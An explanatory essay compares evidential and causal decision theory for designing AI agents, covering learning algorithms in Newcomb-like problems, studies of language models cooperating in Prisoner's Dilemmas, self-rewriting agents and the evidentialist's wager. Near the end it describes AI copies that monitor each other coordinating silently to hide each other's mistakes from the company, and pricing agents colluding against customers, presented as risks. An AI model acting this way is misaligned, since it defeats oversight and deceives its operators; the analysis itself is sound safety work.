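An agent that takes one box with probability p earns p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of p, in the agent's records, taking both boxes pays 5 more. Like Garrabrant's exploring agent, it drifts towards the action that looks better and ends up earning 5.

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of each action in each situation and use those estimates to choose. They assume that the agent eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. They prove that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are the best available to an agent that follows it. If some other action were better, the agent would eventually learn this and change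 its policy. Several standard algorithms, including Q-learning, meet the assumptions if they keep exploring and adjust their estimates at a suitable rate.

An agent that stops exploring can escape this result. Its estimates then only need to be accurate for the actions it still takes, so it could settle on one box and never learn that taking both would have paid more. Not learning this earns it more money in this problem, but it could equally well have settled on a bad action.

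A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. The only ratifiable policy, and also the best, is to choose each city half the time, which gives an even chance of survival and an expected reward of 5. A common type of learner can never do this, because it takes whichever action currently looks best, apart from a small and shrinking amount of exploration. While it goes mostly to Damascus, so does Death, and the learner's average reward there falls until Aleppo looks better. It then goes mostly to Aleppo, where the same thing happens. As it explores less, its expected reward approaches 0.

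Another type of learner, softmax, chooses an action more often the better it looks, and can settle on a mixture of actions. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy when the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles.

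The trouble comes from assigning values to actions. A learner that assigned values to whole policies would find that always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent that plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward its uncertainty allows.

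The theorem does not cover policy-gradient algorithms, which developers often use to train language models. These algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest makes an action more likely when its reward exceeds the agent's current average. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, that would also push the agent towards taking both boxes.

### Who calculates the reward

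In all these examples the reward is the payoff. In practice a person or another program often has to judge how well an agent has done, and that judgement may depend on a decision theory. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise the score it receives from an overseer. The overseer scores each action by how much utility it expects the world to contain, which it can calculate by conditioning on the action, as in EDT, or by intervening on it, as in CDT.

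Which theory governs the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees. If the overseer in Newcomb's problem sees how much money the agent made, the score reflects that amount whichever theory the overseer favours, and the agent uses its own theory to maximise the score.

Now suppose the overseer sees only the action, because the money goes straight into an investment that nobody checks. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Even a causal agent then takes one box, since its choice causes the score. A causal overseer always scores two-boxing 1,000 higher, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes.

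Once the agent has taken one box, a causal overseer agrees that the opaque box is probably full, so the accurate score is 900,000. But if she gives accurate scores, she teaches the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To teach it to take both boxes, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of what happened.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the agent to follow the overseer's decision theory should have the overseer give scores before it sees any results. These scores would be less accurate, so the agent might learn more slowly. He assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and he considers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world. Because of these limits, we cannot use his result to predict which theory a system will learn, but it does show that we cannot infer a system's decision theory from its learning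 algorithm alone. For example, a language model trained on people's ratings of its advice may pick up the raters' views about Newcomb's problem if the raters never see how the advice turns out.

### Learning from other people's decisions

Averages can also mislead when they come from people who knew more than the learner does. Conditional prediction markets are an example. Traders bet on an outcome, and the market refunds their stakes unless a particular decision is made. Under futarchy, a proposal developed by the economist Robin Hanson, an organisation would compare the prices for its options and choose the one with the best forecast. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes such markets as a form of EDT, because their prices reflect whatever is correlated with a decision as well as what the decision causes.

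The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this makes the prices a bad guide to action. In one example, traders think firing Tesla's chief executive would slightly raise the share price. They have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him and wants to destroy the company to ruin him. Her firing him would be evidence that the rumour is true.

Some illustrative numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the shares are worth 100 if nothing happens, firing him adds 2, and a chair with a grudge takes away 30 whether or not she fires him. Traders think there is a 10% chance that she has a grudge. They expect her to fire him with 90% probability if she does and 10% if she does not. If she fires him, the probability of a grudge rises to

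(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

and the shares are worth 102 − 0.5 × 30 = 87. If she keeps him, the probability falls to about 1% and they are worth about 99.6. The market seems to show that firing him would cost almost 13, when it would add 2.

This is a good objection to following the market, but a weaker one to EDT. The chair knows whether she bears a grudge, and given that knowledge, firing him adds 2 under either theory, as we would expect from the tickle defence. The mistake is to base her decision on the conditional probabilities of people who know less about her than she does. A program that learns from records of human decisions risks the same mistake whenever the records leave out some of the reasons for those decisions.

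Hanson, who replied to Dynomight in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, thinks the problem is manageable. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision draws on information that the prices lack. He suggests letting insiders trade and telling traders when a decision is about to be made. An organisation could also commit to rolling two dice and, if both show one, deciding by coin toss. Prices conditional on that roll would give causal estimates, since a coin toss reveals nothing about anyone's motives. The drawback is that the organisation would make one decision in 36 at random, which is a form of exploration.

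Dynomight doubts that putting the market itself in charge would help. Suppose a market will toss whichever of two coins has the more expensive contracts, and each contract pays $1 if its coin is tossed and lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A trader may pay more than 60 cents for a contract on B, hoping that others will find out which kind it is. If they find that it always lands tails, its price will fall, the market will toss A instead, and she will get her money back. If nobody finds out, the market may toss B, although A is more likely to land heads.

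A commenter replies that the trader can count on a refund only while B is unlikely to be tossed. Once B is about to win and nobody has learned anything new, a contract that costs 61 cents is worth 59, so she should sell. On this view, the market can still pick the best option while setting misleading prices for the rest. Dynomight answers that nobody has stated the assumptions under which the prices would be right. The commenter's argument seems to make the problem less serious, but it depends on traders noticing in time that their bets are about to count.

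### Stated attitudes

A language model's decision theory is harder to identify than a simple learner's. Its *stated attitude* is the view it gives when asked which theory or act is right. Its *choice* in a game described in a prompt may not fit that view. Its *decision rule*, the process that produces its choices across situations, might match neither. For example, a model could defend one-boxing because its training data contains many defences of it, but still ignore the kind of correlation that supports one-boxing when it acts for a user.

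The best evidence so far is about language models' attitudes to the two theories. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, Anthropic found that greater capability went with attitudes "more favorable to EDT". *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes this finding and credits a 2025 study by Oesterheld and others with first reporting the trend. That study used a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems.

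Human experts lean the other way. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 73% of decision theorists favoured taking both boxes. More capable models may be better at working through the evidential arguments, or at accounting for the fact that a program can have copies. Their training data may also include more of what AI researchers have written in favour of one-boxing. We can't distinguish these explanations using a correlation across models, and the correlation gives us little reason to think that EDT is correct.

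### Cooperation at different levels of similarity

Kundu and colleagues tested choices. They gave nine language models a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the model's own points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent had received the same information. They also gave it a percentage for how similar the two agents' decision-making was, meaning how alike they were in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same strategic problem. This percentage ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and the researchers took ten samples for each decision.

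When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The stated figure changed the choices of most models:

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises gradually from none to full |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from none to full |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none to full |
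| GPT-4o | Mixed throughout, rising slowly |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to 0% |

The six models that went from full defection to full cooperation all completed the change between 60% and 80% similarity. An evidential calculation gives roughly this range, depending on what the similarity figure means. If X is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 2X and defecting is worth X + 3 × (1 − X), so cooperating is better once X is above 75%. The figure could instead mean that the other agent matches the choice with probability X and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then still worth 2X, but defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. If similarity rises in steps of ten percentage points, an agent would begin to cooperate at 80% on the first reading and at 60% on the second.

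Kundu and colleagues formalize an idea close to the second reading. In their model, a shared strategy is stable at similarity b if no player would gain by switching, assuming each other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps the shared strategy. At b = 0, a stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the others' choices as given. At b = 1, the players act as exact copies, and only the best shared strategy is stable. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only stable strategy when b is above ½.

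Changing the payoffs provides a sharper test. Multiplying them all by 3 or 10 should not affect an evidential agent, and it did not notably affect the language models. Giving each player 3 more points when the other cooperates lowers the formal model's similarity threshold for cooperation from 50% to 20%. With this change, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate at much lower similarity. A causal agent would have defected throughout, because defecting still earns one more point whatever the other agent does.

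Other changes fit less well. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar. Cooperation also fell in a game with three players, although the formal model gives the same 50% threshold for that game. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt stated only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

With ten samples per decision, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the intermediate figures are rough. The switch from no cooperation to full cooperation is much too large to be noise. The researchers used mostly small or inexpensive models and set them to low reasoning effort where they could. More capable models have appeared since, so the results may not describe current systems.

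### What the reasoning traces contain

The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and Kundu and colleagues had another language model check each of these traces for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own points was important in every setting, while concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. *Superrationality*, the idea that players who reason alike should expect to choose alike, became more common as the stated similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of traces. So the models seem to have cooperated because they calculated that it would earn them more points, not out of kindness to a similar agent.

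In its reasoning traces, GPT 5.4 mini tended to give the causal argument: it treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not control, even at 100% similarity, and concluded that defecting was dominant. But a model that recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma and repeated the textbook answer could produce the same traces. A trace is also model output, and it may leave out whatever determined the choice.

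### Responses to meaningless scores

Kundu and colleagues next added the source of the similarity scores to the prompts. Some prompts said the scores came from a test of moral judgement, personality or expert knowledge, and others said they compared random die rolls or coin tosses. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to high scores even when the scores compared random outcomes. DeepSeek and Gemma identified those scores as noise, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

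These responses are a problem for the view that the models follow EDT. Matching die rolls are no evidence that two agents will make matching choices, so a competent evidential agent would ignore them. It might still cooperate because it believes the other agent is also a language model and probably reasons as it does, but matching rolls would not strengthen that belief. The models appear to have learned that high similarity is a reason to cooperate without reliably checking whether the similarity is relevant.

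People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. Someone could invent a high score to persuade a deployed agent to cooperate, and then exploit the agent.

Naming a source in the prompt also changed Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior. Its cooperation rose steadily and was generally high from 60% upwards, whereas without a named source it had fallen to zero above 80%. The earlier peak is therefore weak evidence about any settled decision rule.

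In a final experiment, the researchers calculated real similarity scores and had the models play each other. Two models would average 2 points if both always cooperated and 1 if both always defected. The models averaged 1.73 points when the scores measured agreement on moral questions, and 1.02 when the scores measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models often gave different answers.

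The researchers also let each model judge the similarity after reading the other's answers and explanations. The average for the exam then rose to 1.62, because the models judged that they were much more alike than their answers showed. This made them cooperate more, but for a poor reason, since an evidential agent needs accurate conditional probabilities to decide well and these models overestimated one of the most important.

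### Cooperation for other reasons

Other studies from 2026 help separate evidential reasoning from a general tendency to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues report that Za, Panos and Cuheln told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. They say cooperation depended on whether the models expected shared reasoning, not on whether the other player was the same model. An evidential agent should make this distinction, since two copies of a model with different instructions may choose differently. Meulemans and others studied agents that infer how similar they are from earlier interactions, which is closer to how deployed systems might meet.

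*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most played over several rounds. Cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time, although it almost never did so in Kundu and colleagues' single-round game without a similarity score. Repetition gives even a causal agent a reason to cooperate, because defecting now may cause the other player to retaliate later.

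That reason disappears in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of ten and never in the tenth, as an agent concerned only with retaliation would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the tenth. An evidential agent might do that if it thought the other player would reason the same way. But Affonso reports that Claude's traces mention fairness and mutual benefit, and a model that values fairness can cooperate under either theory.

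## Reasons for and against designing an agent to reason evidentially

Current language models do not clearly follow either theory, but developers might want to steer later systems towards one of them. The simplest reason to choose EDT is that an evidential agent needs fewer parts. It calculates its estimates from a predictive model, and developers already know how to train good predictors. A causal agent also needs a causal diagram. A functional agent needs a way to work out what would follow if its own program gave a different output, and nobody has a general method for that.

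The causal diagram may be hard to draw. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains that it must represent the agent's action as a single variable, so that the agent can intervene on it. But a program's action arises from many transistors, and a program that runs on several machines at once has no obvious boundary. A diagram that reduces the action to one variable may also leave out side effects, such as the machine overheating when a choice takes too much computation. An evidential agent does not need to isolate its action. If its model links a choice with overheating, that choice gets a lower conditional expected utility.

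Someone who builds an evidential agent doesn't have to draw a causal diagram but does have to make sure that the conditional probabilities are sensible, so the advantage is smaller than it seems. As the 5-and-10 problem shows, a model that predicts the agent perfectly may have no sound estimate for the actions the agent rejects. Where the estimates exist, they also reflect whatever would lead the agent to do something unusual, such as a cosmic ray hitting its hardware. The tradeoff looks good for an agent that makes similar decisions thousands of times, but poor for one facing a new decision with no record to learn from.

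### Cooperation without communication

Evidential agents can cooperate with their copies without exchanging messages, which may be more useful to AI systems than to people. Kundu and colleagues point out that AI agents that meet will often be running on the same language model, partly because users want one of the few most capable models. Even models from different companies make similar errors. Exact copies will still be rare, because they would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

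The similarity does not have to be perfect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kundu and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An evidential agent cooperates if it is more than 75% confident that the other player will match its choice. The other player can also be human. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* imagines an AI system in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy.

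Cooperation of this kind is less dependable in large groups. In a game with n players, suppose each thinks that any other player would join it in switching strategy with probability b. Kundu and colleagues prove that a shared strategy that is stable on this assumption pays each player at most

R × (1 − b^(n−1))

less than the best shared strategy, where R is the gap between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With b at 0.95, the shortfall can be no more than 5% of R between two players, but among ten it can be as much as 37%.

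### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own code may replace its decision theory, and a causal agent would do so if it expected to meet copies or predictors. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a causal agent that is about to be copied and will then play the same Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy:

1. If it leaves its code alone, both will defect and it will get 1.
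2. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with the copy, the copy will inherit the change, both will cooperate, and it will get 2.
3. Rewriting causes the better result, so CDT recommends it.

If the agent can first rewrite itself only after it has been copied, it declines to do so. Rewriting itself would no longer change the copy's code, and it would get one point less by cooperating, whatever the copy did.

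The agent's successor follows whatever rule had the best expected effects at the moment of the change. Suppose the change happens at noon, and the agent may later face Newcomb's problem. If the predictor will scan the agent at one o'clock, being a one-boxer by then causes her to fill the box, so the successor takes one box. If she scanned it at eleven, the change can no longer affect the contents, and a rule of taking one box would only lose the agent $1,000, so the successor takes both. The timing matters only because it determines whether the change can influence the prediction. The successor would therefore also take both boxes if the predictor makes her forecast next year by studying the old code.

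Anyone who has the old code can exploit this. In a case called Retro Blackmail, a researcher has an AI trader's original code and a computer virus that would cost her and the trader $150 million each. Once she releases the virus, only a payment of $100 million from the trader can stop it. She will release it only if she concludes from the code that the trader will pay. The trader knows this and can rewrite itself to refuse. A causal trader declines to do so because it reasons that her forecast depends on the old code, which it cannot affect, and that refusing would cost it an extra $50 million if she releases the virus. She foresees this reasoning and releases the virus. If the trader is certain she has already predicted that it will pay, it will even spend $49 million to stop somebody else from rewriting it to refuse.

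An evidential trader would accept the change, since accepting is evidence that the researcher will find from its code that it accepts. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* holds that EDT is unstable too. An evidential agent that foresees XOR blackmail, for example, wants to commit to refusing, so it would also rewrite itself to follow a policy that looks best from its present beliefs. Its successor would take one box even if the predictor had scanned the original agent before the rewrite. But if the original agent had already seen that the box was full, the successor would still take both. EDT therefore handles predictions made before the rewrite better than CDT does, but a designer can't rely on an evidential agent to keep its original decision theory.

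### Cooperation in a large universe

Agents can be correlated even if they can never interact. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that modern physics points to a very large universe, or to many universes. If so, a great many agents probably reason much as we do but are beyond the reach of any signal from us. Some of them may care about what happens everywhere, as some people do. If we take their values into account when we act here, that is evidence that they take ours into account where they are. Both sides can then gain, as they would from trade, though neither ever learns what the other did. The agents who help us need not be the ones we help, so long as everyone faces the same kind of choice and thinks about it in the same way.

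Oesterheld concludes that to get the full benefit, all participants should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. He thinks we can get at least weak evidence about what distant agents value, but his practical advice is general. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and ensuring that our descendants, who will be better placed to work out the details, take part. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

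Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose a million distant agents share our values and a million have different ones. Each can do 1 unit of good by its own values, or follow a compromise that does 0.8 units of good by both sets of values. Our following the compromise makes each agent who shares our values more likely to follow it by an amount s, and each of the others by an amount d. Judged by our values, the expected change elsewhere is

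1,000,000 × (0.8 × d − 0.2 × s)

The compromise is therefore worth following only if d is more than about a quarter of s. With so many agents, whether it is worth following depends on the ratio of the correlations and hardly at all on their strength.

That ratio may well be too low. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. If s were 1% and d only 0.1%, following the compromise would lose 1,200 units in the example. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a forum post about choosing which problems to work on, accepts the argument in theory but expresses doubt that it should change what anyone does. To act on it, we would need to know that agents with other values are correlated with us, what they value, how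 common each set of values is, and what would help them. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which did some of the research on ECL, no longer treats it as a priority, according to its *Overview*.

ECL is therefore a weak reason to build evidential agents. Even if the argument is sound, an agent might not be able to work out from it what to do. An AI system that acted on it would also use some of its owners' resources to promote the values of strangers, in return for benefits that nobody could ever check.

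### The evidentialist's wager

Even people who think CDT is probably correct may have a reason to act on EDT. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who is unsure between the theories should hedge, giving extra weight to whichever theory implies higher stakes. Correlated agents raise the stakes only under EDT, so if there are enough of them, the altruist should act on EDT.

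Their example is a Newcomb problem about medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is 99% accurate, and each dose saves one life. The evidential values are:

- Box B only: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives

EDT therefore favours one box by 8.8 lives, while CDT favours both boxes by one life. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in CDT and weights each theory's stakes by its confidence in that theory. One-boxing gets 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and two-boxing gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the agent takes both boxes. The options would tie if the stakes under EDT were 99 lives, which is 11.25 times as large.

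Now add other agents elsewhere who face the same kind of choice. Suppose that our agent's taking one box makes each of them just one percentage point more likely to do so. Each then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT, and with N of them the total is

8.8 + 0.088 × N

This reaches 99 when N is 1,025. If N is any larger, the agent should take one box, even though it is 99% confident in the theory that recommends taking both. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative, citing an estimate that the Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives of normal length.

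The wager applies only to agents who care about strangers, so it gives a purely selfish agent no reason to change its mind. The wager also supports functional decision theory as much as EDT, because a functional agent also considers correlated decisions.

Some philosophers think an agent should simply follow the decision theory it finds most credible, without hedging. To show why hedging is attractive, MacAskill and colleagues change Newcomb's problem so that the transparent box is empty. CDT is then indifferent between taking one box and taking two, while EDT strongly favours taking one. It seems clear that a causal theorist with even slight doubts should take one box, since by her own theory she loses nothing by doing so. But an agent that is unsure which theory is correct should presumably also be unsure whether to hedge, and unsure how to handle that doubt, which leads to an infinite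 regress. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has some solution.

### Comparing stakes and counting opponents

Hedging also needs a common scale for the two theories' stakes. MacAskill and colleagues give both theories the same utilities, on the grounds that they disagree only about which probabilities to use. A critic might object that this biases the comparison, as a common scale can do in ethics. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's welfare, while average utilitarianism values the average. If we make the two agree about a world with one person, then in a world of n people an extra unit of welfare for everybody counts n times as much under the total view. The total view then almost always decides the choice, and some philosophers take this as proof that the scale is wrong.

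The reply is that the stakes are sometimes lower under EDT. Suppose an agent faces a Newcomb problem in which the opaque box may hold $20,000 for a good charity and the clear box holds $10,000. Its evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and gives his winnings to a cause that exactly undoes the charity's work. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, EDT would favour one box by $9,600 if the agent were alone. The twin makes the same choice, which cancels half of that and leaves $4,800, while CDT still favours both boxes by $10,000. This shows that the scale does not favour EDT by definition. But MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are very rare in a universe full of correlated agents, so EDT would nearly always win in practice. The critic may still find that suspicious.

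The universe could contain many evil twins, and also agents who tend to do the opposite of what we do. MacAskill and colleagues answer that an exact balance between helpful and harmful correlations would be a striking coincidence. If most were harmful, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and its stakes would still be enormous. This answer is not enough, because an agent has to act on what it expects, and it may not know whether helpful or harmful correlations predominate. If it thinks the two possibilities equally likely, the expected gains and losses from distant agents cancel, and the stakes under EDT fall back to 8.8 lives. The wager therefore needs evidence that correlated agents mostly share our aims. Each of us knows of at least one agent who reasons as we do and has our values, namely oneself, but this is only weak evidence.

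Hedging between the two theories can also lead a causal theorist to follow EDT's least attractive advice. For a homeowner who receives the termite letter, paying is $999,000 better than refusing under EDT and $1,000 worse under CDT. If she weights these stakes by her confidence in each theory, she should pay the blackmailer whenever her confidence in EDT exceeds 0.1%, even if no other agent is correlated with her.

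An infinite universe makes this sensitivity extreme. Infinitely many people then get the cure whatever the agent does, so MacAskill and colleagues compare acts by their expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent. As the regions grow, the stakes under EDT increase without limit while those under CDT stay the same, so any confidence in EDT above zero is enough to favor the act EDT recommends. Many people will see this as a reason to distrust the method. Comparing acts by region also makes the value of a universe depend on where people are. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both.

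### Correlations that are hard to estimate

An evidential agent's decisions are only as good as its estimates of how its choices correlate with other events, and it often cannot check those estimates. After cooperating, it may see what its counterpart did, but not what the counterpart would have done if the agent had defected. If the counterpart is in a distant galaxy, the agent cannot observe even what it did. Two evidential agents with the same information could also disagree about how closely a third resembles them, and their later observations might not settle the disagreement.

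An evidential agent can lose out by overestimating how likely the other player is to make the same choice. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it puts the chance of a matching choice at 80% when the true figure is 60%. It cooperates and expects 1.6, but its average payoff is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Defecting would have averaged 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. A causal agent cannot make this mistake, because it defects whatever the figure is. The language models that judged their similarity to one another rated it much too high, so designers have reason to worry about such errors.

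The right estimate of the correlation between two agents' choices also depends on details of the agent's own reasoning. Two copies that both ask only whether to cooperate may be almost certain to make the same choice. The correlation may weaken if one copy notices something in its instructions that the other's instructions lack, and may weaken further as that copy thinks about how to take advantage of the other. If the correlation has weakened and the copy keeps using the original estimate, it will overestimate how likely the other is to choose as it does.

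### Whom the cooperation serves

A company that runs many copies of an AI system may be in the position of the police in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who want both prisoners to confess. Suppose the company has two copies check each other's work. A copy gains 1 for reporting a fault in the other's work and loses 3 if the other reports a fault in its own. Both copies know that both have made mistakes. Causal copies that want a high score report each other, and each ends up with −2. An evidential copy expects that if it stays silent, the other will too, so both stay silent and end up with 0. The company never learns of the mistakes, and monitoring messages between the copies would not help because they sent none.

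The copies in this example care about their own scores. If both instead wanted the company to have accurate reports, they would report the mistakes under either theory. Evidential reasoning is dangerous here because it helps agents with the wrong goals act together, so the danger matters most to a designer who is unsure what goals a system has.

Copies of an agent that work for different people create other conflicts. If two shops use the same pricing agent, both copies might keep prices high without any agreement, which benefits the shops at their customers' expense. An individual owner may also not want a cooperative copy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* accepts that someone who can change one agent's code after copying but before it acts should make it defect. If every owner can do this, the cooperation that made the design attractive may not last.

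### Choosing a policy and leaving the theory open

A designer may not have to decide which theory is true. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is rational, from a decision procedure, which an agent follows to choose. CDT as a criterion does not recommend building agents that use CDT as a procedure. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, CDT recommends paying a blackmailer who has already released a virus, but also building agents that would refuse to pay.

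In many cases, causal and evidential designers would want the same policy. If Newcomb's predictor will examine the finished agent, building a one-boxer causes her to predict that it will take one box, so both designers would build a one-boxer. They can still disagree about whether the agent is rational to take only one box. On this view, designers should ask which policy will work best across the situations an agent is likely to face, and leave the question of which individual acts are rational to philosophers.

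This removes much of the practical disagreement, but not all of it. The designer still needs beliefs to judge policies by, including beliefs about how similar other agents will be. A version of CDT that chooses whole policies still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it cannot influence the old code. Designers' choices can also be correlated. Suppose two companies separately build agents that will meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither agent can read the other's code. A causal designer takes the rival's design as given and builds an agent that defects, whereas an evidential designer who thinks her rival reasons as she does builds one that cooperates.
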